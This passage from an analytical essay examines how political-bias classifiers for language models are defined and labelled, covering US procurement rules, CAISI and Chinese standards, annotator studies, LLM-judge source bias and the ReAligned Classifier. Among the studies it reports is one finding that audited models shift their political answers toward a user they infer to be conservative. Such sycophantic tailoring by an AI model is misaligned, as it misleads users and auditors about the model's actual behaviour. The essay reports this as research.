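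Under that wording, an unintended slant from the training data doesn't clearly violate the second principle's rule for developers, and a slant that the developer discloses may be acceptable. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma, which gives a labeller working from the order a reason to look harder for progressive slant than for conservative slant. Vought's restatement of the principle in the memorandum leaves out the example and singles out neither side.

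Vought sets no pass mark or standard test. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. An agency must at least request the developer's acceptable use policy, its summary documents on the model or data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can therefore meet the minimum without asking for a specific test of political slant. It may request more, including the results and methods of bias tests, any training that took place abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. If the seller did not develop the model, the agency may also ask about classifiers the seller uses to modify the model's output. The requirements exempt national security systems, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the director extends it.

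The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) turns this into a contract clause. Under the clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Even an accidental slant would count, because the clause concerns results, while Vought's wording for developers concerns intention. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check again each year. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost, and the department can withhold payment or end the contract if it doesn't.

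Taken literally, the words "any viewpoint" conflict with truth-seeking, because a model that reports the killings in Beijing in 1989 disfavours the viewpoint that they never happened. The department presumably does not want models to be neutral about that, but the clause does not state which principle takes priority. The clause also does not cover the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories, because the department found the rules too complex to apply to research for now.

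US diplomats have used the same vocabulary against Chinese developers. Satter (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes a State Department cable alleging that unauthorised campaigns of "distillation", or training one model on another's answers, undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth‑seeking". Vought's memorandum requires vendors to show that their models meet this standard, whereas the cable treats American models as already meeting it.

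### Tests for another government's narratives

A tester can also define bias as agreement with one particular government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this when it tested models from DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP [Chinese Communist Party] narratives" as American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, one model, DeepSeek V3.1, aligned with misleading party talking points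 in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. American models did so in 2 to 3 percent, which is a useful baseline because their developers are not suspected of serving the Chinese government.

Later in 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions, so the results are not comparable with the DeepSeek figures above. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answer to a question aligns with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the alignment.

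Describing the claims as "inaccurate and misleading" ties the score at least partly to evidence, while calling them "talking points" does not, because a talking point can be true. Chinese officials often say that hundreds of millions of people in China have escaped poverty since the late 1970s, and World Bank figures support them. If a list of talking points included that claim, a model would raise its score by accurately agreeing with it. The centre calls the result a measure of censorship, but its short definition mentions only agreement, not refusals. The test also checks for slant in only one direction, so a model that repeated every claim the State Department makes about China could score zero.

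It therefore matters who wrote the list. NIST reports that the centre built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Separately, The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* carries a Reuters account of State and Commerce Department officials who put standard lists of questions to Chinese models, in Chinese and English, and scored how closely the answers followed the party's line. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing "malign foreign influence" and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". By Antony's test, the centre has a strong interest in the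 result. That is a reason to publish the list of narratives along with the evidence against each one. It does not refute the findings, and the gap between Kimi's Chinese and English answers would be hard to explain as American prejudice.

The evaluation company Vals AI has been more open about its viewpoint. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), it put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, varying the language and the information about who was asking. An answer shows a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. Any one of these is enough, so agreeing with an official position counts even when the position is correct. Readers can at least see the standpoint and allow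 for it.

Ozerov also found that some Chinese models criticise the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. A labeller who relied on a model's country of origin would mislabel that answer.

### China's lists of prohibited content

The Chinese government's rules come closest to using an official position as the reference point for bias. Seven central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation by China Law Translate). Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official set of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security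 or harms "the nation's image", along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination when they select training data and design algorithms. Article 8 requires providers to write clear labelling rules that meet the measures, train labellers and check samples of their work. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that keeps its model in-house is exempt.

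A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, supplies the detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists drafting organisations that include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. Companies that must meet the criteria therefore helped write them.

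An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including harming the "national image", undermining social stability and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other grounds. The remaining 14 cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable advice. The discrimination list would be familiar in many countries, although region and occupation are less common entries and sexual orientation is not named.

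The State Administration for Market Regulation describes classification models that cover all 31 risks, including social bias, which developers use to filter training data and check answers. Before collecting from a data source, a provider must sample it and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". In tests of the finished model on at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Because this pass rate combines social bias with political content, it does not show whether a model failed for insulting women or for criticising the government.

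Under the standard, a true statement could still break the rule against harming the national image, because accuracy is not a defence and false information is a separate item on the list. The standard's test for accuracy is whether answers conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which combines evidence with something like the average view of a population. Each company also has to write its own test questions and basis for identifying each risk, so a cautious company might prohibit more than the drafters intended.

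A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite prohibited content. It can't safely comply by refusing everything, because it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which must include questions on China's political system, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs". "What is the Belt and Road Initiative?" would fit into the second set, where D is a fault, as it is for OpenAI. A company would probably put a direct question about the Tiananmen killings in the first set, where D would be the required answer.

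It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. The T in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, although its introduction links it to the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow such standards while they rush to develop new models. The critical answer from GLM-5.3 Flash is consistent with that doubt, but it is weak evidence because a company can filter its public service in China more strictly than the model it releases abroad.

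### Seven definitions applied to the four answers

The verdicts below are inferences from the written criteria, because none of these authors has judged the four invented answers about the Belt and Road.

| Author | Reference point | Treatment of refusal | Probable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objectivity as its Model Spec defines it, with balance between legitimate views | A fault unless the Model Spec justifies it | A and C biased; B close to unbiased; D biased |
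| Anthropic | Equal treatment of opposing requests | A separate measure | No even-handedness score for a single answer; B acknowledges opposing views; D counts as a refusal |
| Vought | Accuracy, and neutrality between ideologies | No explicit rule | A and C fail on accuracy; B passes; D unclear |
| Department of Energy | Accuracy, and no default preference for any viewpoint | No explicit rule | A and C fail; B passes; D favours nobody |
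| CAISI | A list of Communist Party narratives | Not part of the short definition | A scores high; B low; C lowest; D unclear |
| Ozerov | A Western liberal-democratic perspective | Not part of the definition | A leans pro-China; B near the middle; C least pro-China; D unclear |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Official values, and "mainstream perception" | Required for extreme questions, rarely allowed for others | A passes; B at risk; C fails; D a fault on this question |

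The definitions produce the most different results for answer C. OpenAI would mark it down as one-sided, but it would score very well on a test that measures only agreement with Beijing. A developer who used such a test as a reward could train a model towards C without deciding that C was a good answer. Under Anthropic's method, a model could pass as even-handed if it gave A to a user who asked for the case for the Belt and Road and C to a user who asked for the case against it, because the two answers are about equally long and contain about equally little evidence.

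The verdicts on B depend on how a labeller treats reported speech. B attributes "debt-trap diplomacy" to critics and "cooperation for mutual benefit" to the Chinese government. The Chinese standard does not specify whether quoting a criticism harms the national image, and CAISI's short definition does not specify whether quoting a talking point counts as aligning with it, so the labeller will have to decide.

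## Choosing who labels the examples

A developer can pay people or instruct a language model to decide the cases that the written criteria leave open. Either way, the labels reflect the labeller's own standard as well as the written one, and the classifier learns a mix of the two.

### What annotators bring to a text

Some of the clearest evidence on human labellers comes from the related task of labelling posts as toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on a crowd-work website to rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. The participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including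 how far they denied racial inequality or resented minorities, and how harmful they thought hate speech was.

These attitudes predicted the ratings of the anti-Black posts fairly well. Annotators who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale tended to rate the posts as less racist, with a correlation of -0.57, where 0 means no relation and -1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was -0.44 for conservative politics and 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the differences between annotators' ratings, and politics for about a fifth.

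The annotators' own race mattered much less. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ reliably. A developer who balanced a team only by race could still end up with annotators who mostly shared one attitude.

Conservatives found the swearing slightly more offensive than liberals did, with a correlation of 0.17, so they were not simply more lenient. People with traditional values found it more offensive still (0.25). A developer can correct for an annotator who marks everything harshly by subtracting that person's average, but this doesn't work for someone who is lenient about one kind of text and strict about another.

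The second study was more like ordinary labelling work, with 173 people and 571 posts. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning no longer predicted those ratings reliably. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. That finding rests mainly on this second study, in which some of the posts contained swearwords or slurs. In the first study, where the dialect posts had neither, the link with politics was very weak and fell just short of statistical significance.

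Sap and colleagues then checked whether a finished classifier's scores matched some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. They ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they describe this part as a pilot. The result is weak evidence that a classifier can match one group's judgments more closely than another's, and it doesn't show why Perspective API's scores did.

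The study is a limited guide to political slant. It asked people for their own perceptions without defining toxicity, so detailed criteria might have narrowed the differences. But researchers have found bias against African American English even in some datasets whose annotators worked from detailed criteria. The study included only people living in the United States, because attitudes to race and politics vary so much around the world, and nobody rated a text about China. Still, opinions about race strongly affected how participants labelled racism, so opinions about Beijing probably affect how people label texts about China.

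### From a pool of annotators to one label

Developers usually collect several votes on each text and keep the majority's answer. This removes some careless mistakes, but it also turns one group's modest lead among the labelers into a larger lead in the labels.

Take answer C, which presents the debt trap as a fact. Suppose that 80 percent of group X would call it biased and only 20 percent of group Y would, and that the developer draws five annotators at random from a large pool that is two-thirds X. The chance that any one of them says "biased" is

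2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The text gets the label "biased" if at least three of the five annotators say so. The chance of exactly three is 0.346, of four 0.259 and of five 0.078, for a total of about 68 percent. If Y makes up two-thirds of the pool instead, with the same text and written criteria, each annotator says "biased" with probability 0.4, and the text gets that label only 32 percent of the time.

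The effect on a classifier can be even larger. If there were 1,000 texts so similar to C that the classifier could not tell them apart, the first pool would label about 683 of them biased, and the second about 317. A classifier trained on the first pool's labels would score each text near 0.68, and one trained on the second pool's labels would score each near 0.32. If the developer counts any text scoring above 0.5 as biased, the first classifier will flag all of these texts and the second will flag none, although only a third of the pool has changed.

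Hiring more people from the same pool makes the label follow that pool's majority more closely, so it does not correct for the choice of pool. With 25 annotators per text instead of five, the first pool would label C biased about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 annotators about 98 percent. The final label also doesn't show that 40 percent of the pool disagreed, which is why some researchers prefer methods that keep the disagreement.

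A developer could recruit equal numbers from X and Y, in which case C would be labelled biased half the time. Equal numbers are a defensible choice, but there are others. For labels on the Belt and Road, a developer could balance Chinese and American annotators, recruit from each country in proportion to its population, or include people from the countries that borrowed. Each pool would produce its own labels, and comparing the numbers of annotators cannot establish which pool is right.

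### What agreement measures

Developers often cite agreement among their annotators as evidence that the labels are good. Measuring agreement is useful because when two careful people with the same instructions keep reaching different answers, the instructions may be vague or the question may have no settled answer. A classifier will also have trouble learning from their conflicting labels. High agreement shows that the annotators apply a common standard, but not that the standard is neutral.

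| Pool | Chance that one annotator calls C biased | Chance that two annotators agree | Chance that a majority of five calls C biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| Two-thirds X | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Half X, half Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-thirds Y | 40% | 52% | 32% |
| All Y | 20% | 68% | 6% |

Labelers agree with each other most in the all-X and all-Y pools, but these two pools reach opposite verdicts on C. Labelers agree least in the balanced pool, so a developer who chose among these pools by level of agreement would reject the balanced one first.

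This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer starts with the pool that is two-thirds X and, as quality control, drops annotators who often vote against the majority. Some of those annotators are careless, but many are members of Y. If this removes all of Y, agreement rises from 52 to 68 percent, which looks like an improvement, but the chance that C is labelled biased also rises, from 68 to 94 percent.

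Newer evidence suggests that language models can raise agreement in a similar way. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared people and models as judges of AI output in global health. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of models agreed at 0.53 on average and pairs of people at 0.32, but a model and a person agreed at only 0.22. Each model's judgments were also very consistent over three runs, at 0.90. A developer who replaced the people with models would therefore report better agreement, but the labels would be further from the ones people would have chosen.

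However, on a measure of agreement across each whole group, people scored slightly higher than models (0.55 against 0.50), apparently because a few models differed from the rest. Leaving out Google's Gemini raised overall agreement by 0.04. That increase doesn't show whether Gemini was the least accurate model or the only one to detect something the others missed. The same doubt applies whenever a developer removes an annotator for disagreeing with the rest. In Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness, model graders also agreed with each other more than people did, but they may have agreed because they missed the same things.

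### Telling a judge who wrote the text

LLM judges are cheap and fast, and developers can give them all the same instructions. Developers might also expect them to be less partial than people, because they have no nationality in the ordinary sense. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how information about a text's author affects LLM judges' evaluations.

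The experiment used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner (also called R1), xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, press freedom, Taiwan's sovereignty and the war in Gaza, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated every statement once under each of ten conditions, on a scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement, which produced 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt did not mention an author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false.

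In the blind condition, the average ratings were above 90 out of 100 for every pairing of writer and judge. "Agreement" here means that a model endorsed a statement, not that two annotators chose the same label. The result implies that the four models hold similar views on most of the topics, and Germani and Spitale take it as evidence against the idea that each model carries its maker's ideology. But the models wrote the statements themselves when asked for "the right position to hold", so the judges saw mainly opinions that a language model would offer. The test could not show how they would rate a statement written by a Chinese diplomat or an American senator.

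Taiwan's sovereignty was the clearest exception. When no author was named, DeepSeek Reasoner gave its own statements on the subject an average score of 91.7 and Grok 2's statements 56.3. On this topic at least, a developer's choice between two judges could change the labels even if neither was told who wrote the text.

All four models gave lower ratings when the author was identified as Chinese, and DeepSeek's fell the most. Its ratings were 6.18 points lower across the whole dataset than when no author was named, and 24.43 points lower on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64, while Mistral's fall of 4.51 was not statistically significant. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 when the author was described as "a person from China".

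The models' explanations for their ratings suggest a reason. DeepSeek's explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. It gave similar reasons for lowering its ratings of a defence of press freedom from 95 to 20 and of a pro-Ukrainian statement from 95 to 15. Grok 2 did the same with an American author, rating a case for universal public healthcare 95 when the writer was "a person" and 0 when the writer was from the United States. Germani and Spitale infer that the ratings depend on whether a text fits the views expected of someone of the writer's nationality, and they do not think the cause is hostility towards Chinese people. They also think post-training may have rewarded the models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. A model's explanation may not match the process that produced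 its score, so this account is plausible but unproven.

If the judge labels text about China as if the state's framing were the opinion of every Chinese person, it would give the lowest marks to writing by Chinese people who disagree with their government. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat a dissident's essay as defective.

The study was later published in *Science Advances* as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), with the same numbers of models, statements and ratings in its abstract. In *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, its account of the published version, the University of Zurich says that blind agreement was over 90 percent "across all topics", which contradicts the preprint's figures for Taiwan. The university also says that DeepSeek's agreement fell by "up to 75 percent" on subjects such as Taiwan, a smaller drop than the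 one from 85 to 0. The two figures may measure different things, since the first could be an average and the second is for a single statement.

The obvious remedy is to remove the author's name, the publication, the country and the name of the model before a judge sees the text. UZH suggests asking the judge twice, with and without the source, or checking the result with a second model. A second model is a weak safeguard, because all four models in the experiment showed the same tendency to some degree. Hiding the source has limits too, because a text in Simplified Chinese that uses the phrases of state media still reveals much about its origin. The experiment also asked the models whether they agreed with a text, not whether it was biased, and the models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Newer judges asked a different question might react less or more, and a developer can find out cheaply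 by repeating the test on the judge it plans to use.

### Instructions that look in one direction

Even when a judge does not know the author, its instructions can determine which faults it finds. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*. Most of them work at Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei, and one is at Taiwan's National Defense University. They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions with no names, places or dates. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded all 7,200 answers, once for Chinese propaganda and once for anti-US sentiment.

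| Model and language | Labelled Chinese propaganda | Labelled anti-US |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 5.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 2.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 0.08% | 0.42% |
| o3-mini-high, Simplified Chinese | 4.83% | 0% |
| o3-mini-high, Traditional Chinese | 1.58% | 0% |
| o3-mini-high, English | 0.17% | 0% |

In the propaganda test, GPT-4o is instructed to score each answer from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: closeness to official ideology, selection of information, emotional language and symbols, treatment of dissent, and use of slogans. A score of 1 on any dimension is enough for the label. Signs of bias include mentioning nothing negative and supporting official positions with examples that Chinese propaganda favours, such as poverty reduction or the Belt and Road Initiative.

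An accurate answer can show both signs. One question asked how cultural events and cooperation between local governments could help a region's economy recover. DeepSeek's answer in Simplified Chinese used only Chinese examples, including an art district in Beijing, and criticised none of them. It received the propaganda label. Its English answer mentioned a festival in Austin, Texas, and Liverpool's year as European Capital of Culture, and did not receive the label. According to the paper, the English answer also covered failures, so the two answers did differ in balance. But if a model had given only American success stories, no test in the study could have labelled its answer American propaganda.

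The two sets of instructions also treat facts differently. In the anti-US test, a factual reference to an American problem, such as a government shutdown, counts as negative only if the answer disparages the country. The propaganda test has no such exception for factual references to Chinese successes. An answer that accurately reported a Chinese success could therefore be labeled propaganda, even if it also reported an American one.

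The threshold for counting an answer as anti-US also differs between the main text, which uses a score of 1 or more, and the instructions to GPT-4o, which require at least 2. A score of 1 covers isolated negative remarks in an objective tone, so whether a calm mention of an American failure makes an answer anti-US depends on which threshold produced the labels.

Huang and colleagues compared samples of GPT-4o's labels with those of one human annotator. The two agreed on 93 percent of the DeepSeek answers sampled for propaganda and 95 percent of those sampled for anti-US sentiment, although the human rejected a fifth of GPT-4o's propaganda labels. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o applied the definition as intended. One annotator's labels can't show whether people with other views would accept the definition. We also can't infer what a search for American propaganda would find from agreement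 about how to search for Chinese propaganda.

The same one-sided test was applied to both models, so its findings are still useful for comparing them, and DeepSeek's higher rates in Chinese are a real difference on what the test measures. But DeepSeek's own training cannot explain all of the language effect, because OpenAI's model also went from almost no responses labeled propaganda in English to nearly 5 percent in Simplified Chinese. As with CAISI's alignment score, a perfect result would not show that a model is neutral.

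A tester can produce the same problem with much shorter instructions. Suppose the tester tells an American model to look for pro-China bias, defined as agreeing with the Communist Party, refusing sensitive questions or leaving out important facts, and uses a French model's answers as the unbiased baseline. The score then measures how far an answer departs from American and French models in Beijing's direction. That is a legitimate comparison if the tester says so openly. But if one answer about Taiwan sets out the dispute and another argues for Taiwan's side, the American model may give the second a better score, because the instructions define only pro-China bias and the second answer is further from it. A developer who used those scores as labels would train the classifier to treat advocacy for Taiwan as unbiased.

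Two-sided instructions reduce this risk. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge receives a left-wing text and a right-wing text on the same subject and must first describe the slant of each. It then rates the answer being tested from 1 (as left-wing as the first text) to 5 (as right-wing as the second), with 3 meaning balanced. For the Belt and Road, a developer could use A and C as the two texts, so that C would count as biased just as A does.

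The choice of the two texts determines the midpoint of such a scale. If the developer kept A but replaced C with a mild criticism of Chinese lending, the midpoint would move towards Beijing's position, and B might start to look anti-Chinese. The scale also has no obvious place for a refusal like D. The scale is still an improvement because anyone can read the two texts and object to them, whereas an instruction to look for bias on one side leaves the other end undefined.

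### Labels for truth alone

A developer could try to avoid these disputes by having labellers mark only whether statements are true. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a political lean even then. Their models are old and small by current standards, but the experiment remains relevant because it separates truth from the other things annotators reward.

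Researchers trained reward models, which score answers the way a bias classifier does, on four sets of paired true and false statements. The sets covered facts about people and places from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other language models. The researchers used Pythia base models in three sizes. At most about 2 percent of any set touched on politics, and they removed what they found. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

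The models' left lean was strongest on labour unions and also clear on renewable energy, but they preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences, with no special focus on truth, also leaned left.

The topics give little support to the general claim that the facts favour the left. Most of the statements are about values or policies, such as whether abortion should be legal, and school science can't prove any of them true. On questions with a large factual part, such as climate change, one party's usual position could be closer to the evidence, and a model trained on true statements might learn to favour it. This would not explain a preference for labour unions, or the opposite preference on taxes.

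The apparent political lean may also come from the test statements. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and it may have worded one side's views more attractively than the other's. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future, while its counterpart is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model trained to score constructive language highly would prefer the first even if it had no political leaning. Fulay and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. Its results resembled those of the larger models on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the lean there, but they did not on the other three sets. A model this simple can detect recurring words and phrases but probably not tone, so the test weakens the objection but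 doesn't rule it out.

The lean could also have been in the base model already. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest. Training on true statements may likewise leave most of a base model's preferences in place. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in Pythia's training data. But a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Fulay and colleagues, found that base models tended to be further to the right than the same models after fine-tuning.

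Later researchers have mostly studied the question in other ways instead of repeating the experiment. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The seven apparently included two of the three existing models that Fulay and colleagues tested. The models' preferences were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education, groups not usually associated with the American left. They were a comparatively poor match for people with more extreme political views. The two results can both be true, because choosing between two partisan statements is a different task from matching the spread of a group's survey answers. Together, they show that describing a reward model as left-leaning is incomplete without naming the test used.

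Researchers who study finished language models face the same difficulty. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats left-leaning bias as an unavoidable result of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the lean may come from tests that force a model to choose an option, since the model it studied answered all 84 open prompts neutrally and with several perspectives. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three standard tests, so the lean is not limited to one questionnaire. But the models moved to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, and those that had leaned furthest left moved most.

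That last result is a reason for caution when writing instructions for an LLM judge. The experiment had models answer survey questions rather than grade texts, but a prompt that introduces the user as a researcher looking for Chinese propaganda gives at least as strong a hint about what the user hopes to find. A developer can check for this by giving the judge the same texts with a prompt from someone looking for American propaganda and seeing which labels change.

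A similar check would help explain what Fulay and colleagues found. Their experiment did not include a comparison model trained on labels unrelated to truth, such as which of two recipes is longer. If the same Pythia models also leaned left after that training, the cause would have to be the base model or the test, not the true statements.

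## Training the classifier and reading its score

Training a classifier on labelled texts is fairly routine. For the ReAligned Classifier, Hartford started from Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest language models, and replaced its usual output, a prediction of the next token, with two numbers, one for "China-biased" and one for "Western-biased". A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Hartford trained all of the model's roughly 1.24 billion weights in a single pass through 1,443,771 labelled examples and tested it on 75,988 others.

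Each example consists of a prompt and an assistant's answer, with a median length of 1,034 tokens. The same answer can deserve different labels depending on the prompt. In Hartford's scheme, a refusal is China-biased if the prompt asks about Tiananmen, but neutral if it asks for help with something illegal. The classifier has no neutral class, however, so it still has to score the second refusal as one of its two classes.

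### Two definitions and five examples

The model card, the page on which Hartford describes the classifier, lists several signs for each class. Any one of them is enough:

- **China-biased:** the answer adopts the Chinese government's framing, defends Communist Party positions, plays down criticism of China, refuses to discuss sensitive topics, or presents state narratives as undisputed.
- **Western-biased:** the answer adopts the framing of Western media or institutions, emphasises human rights criticism, uses terms like "debt-trap diplomacy", or presents Western perspectives on China as the default.

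The card also gives scores for five answers:

| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening in Xinjiang? | Calls the detention centres vocational training and an effective counter-terrorism measure | China-biased, 99.1% |
| What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989? | Declines to help | China-biased, 100.0% |
| Is Xi Jinping a dictator? | Declines to discuss it | China-biased, 100.0% |
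| What is the Belt and Road Initiative? | Calls it debt-trap diplomacy meant to extend Beijing's influence | Western-biased, 80.0% |
| What is happening in Xinjiang? | Reports that many have condemned the treatment of Uyghurs as genocide | Western-biased, 91.6% |

The Belt and Road answer closely resembles C, the invented answer that presents the debt trap as a fact, and it contains a phrase from the definition. Yet it has the lowest score of the five. That score is also unusual compared with results on the test set, where the average loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, was 0.003. If the loss was calculated in the usual way, the correct label typically received a probability of about 99.7 percent.

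The two refusals score 100.0 percent, but both are only a few words long, and Hartford warns that the classifier is less reliable on answers under 50 tokens. If most of the short answers in the training data were refusals, the classifier may have learned to treat shortness as a sign of China bias. It could then mislabel a short, truthful sentence about Tiananmen. Length could be a cue in longer answers too. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

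### What the accuracy figure shows

An accuracy of 99.8 percent amounts to about 150 mistakes on the test set. As with GPT-3's quality filter, the figure measures only how well the classifier reproduces its labels, and Hartford does not state who or what assigned them. At two minutes per text, one person would need about 25 working years to label the whole collection, so the labelling was probably automatic. An LLM judge could have assigned the labels, or they could have been based on each text's source, as OpenAI's were for GPT-3's filter. Labelling by source would count every answer from a Chinese model as China-biased and every answer from an American model as Western-biased.

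Labelling by source would make the accuracy figure much less impressive, because models are easy to tell apart by style. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). With 10,000 texts per model, mostly on everyday subjects, a classifier told DeepSeek's answers from Claude's 99.6 percent of the time and from Gemini's 99.9 percent. Shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy, and it stayed above 90 percent when another model rephrased or translated the texts. A classifier could therefore score almost perfectly on the ReAligned test set by recognising which model wrote each text, without learning anything about framing.

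Nothing on the card indicates that Hartford labelled the data this way, and a user can test for it. Answers about cooking from DeepSeek and Claude should not get systematically different scores. A frank criticism of Beijing should not score as China-biased just because a Chinese model wrote it. GLM-5.3 Flash gave such a criticism when Ozerov asked about human rights.

The card also omits the label that balanced answers such as B received, but the classifier's accuracy narrows the possibilities. If the labellers had assigned these answers to the two classes at random, no classifier could have got more than about half of them right. Since this one was wrong on only 0.2 percent of the test set, such answers could have made up no more than about 0.4 percent of it, or roughly 300 texts. Balanced answers must therefore have been either rare or labelled in a predictable way. If they were rare, the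 classifier had few examples from which to learn how to score them. If the labellers nearly always put them in the Western-biased class, it learned to treat balance as a Western bias.

### Definitions that are not mirror images

A labeller can look up the Chinese government's positions, which set the standard for the China-biased class. The standard for the Western-biased class is "Western media/institutional framing", but Western newspapers, governments and human rights bodies disagree among themselves. Both labels are named after places but describe positions that people anywhere can hold. An American economist who argues that fears about Chinese loans are exaggerated could count as China-biased for playing down criticism, and a Chinese lawyer who writes about torture in police custody could count as Western-biased for emphasising human rights.

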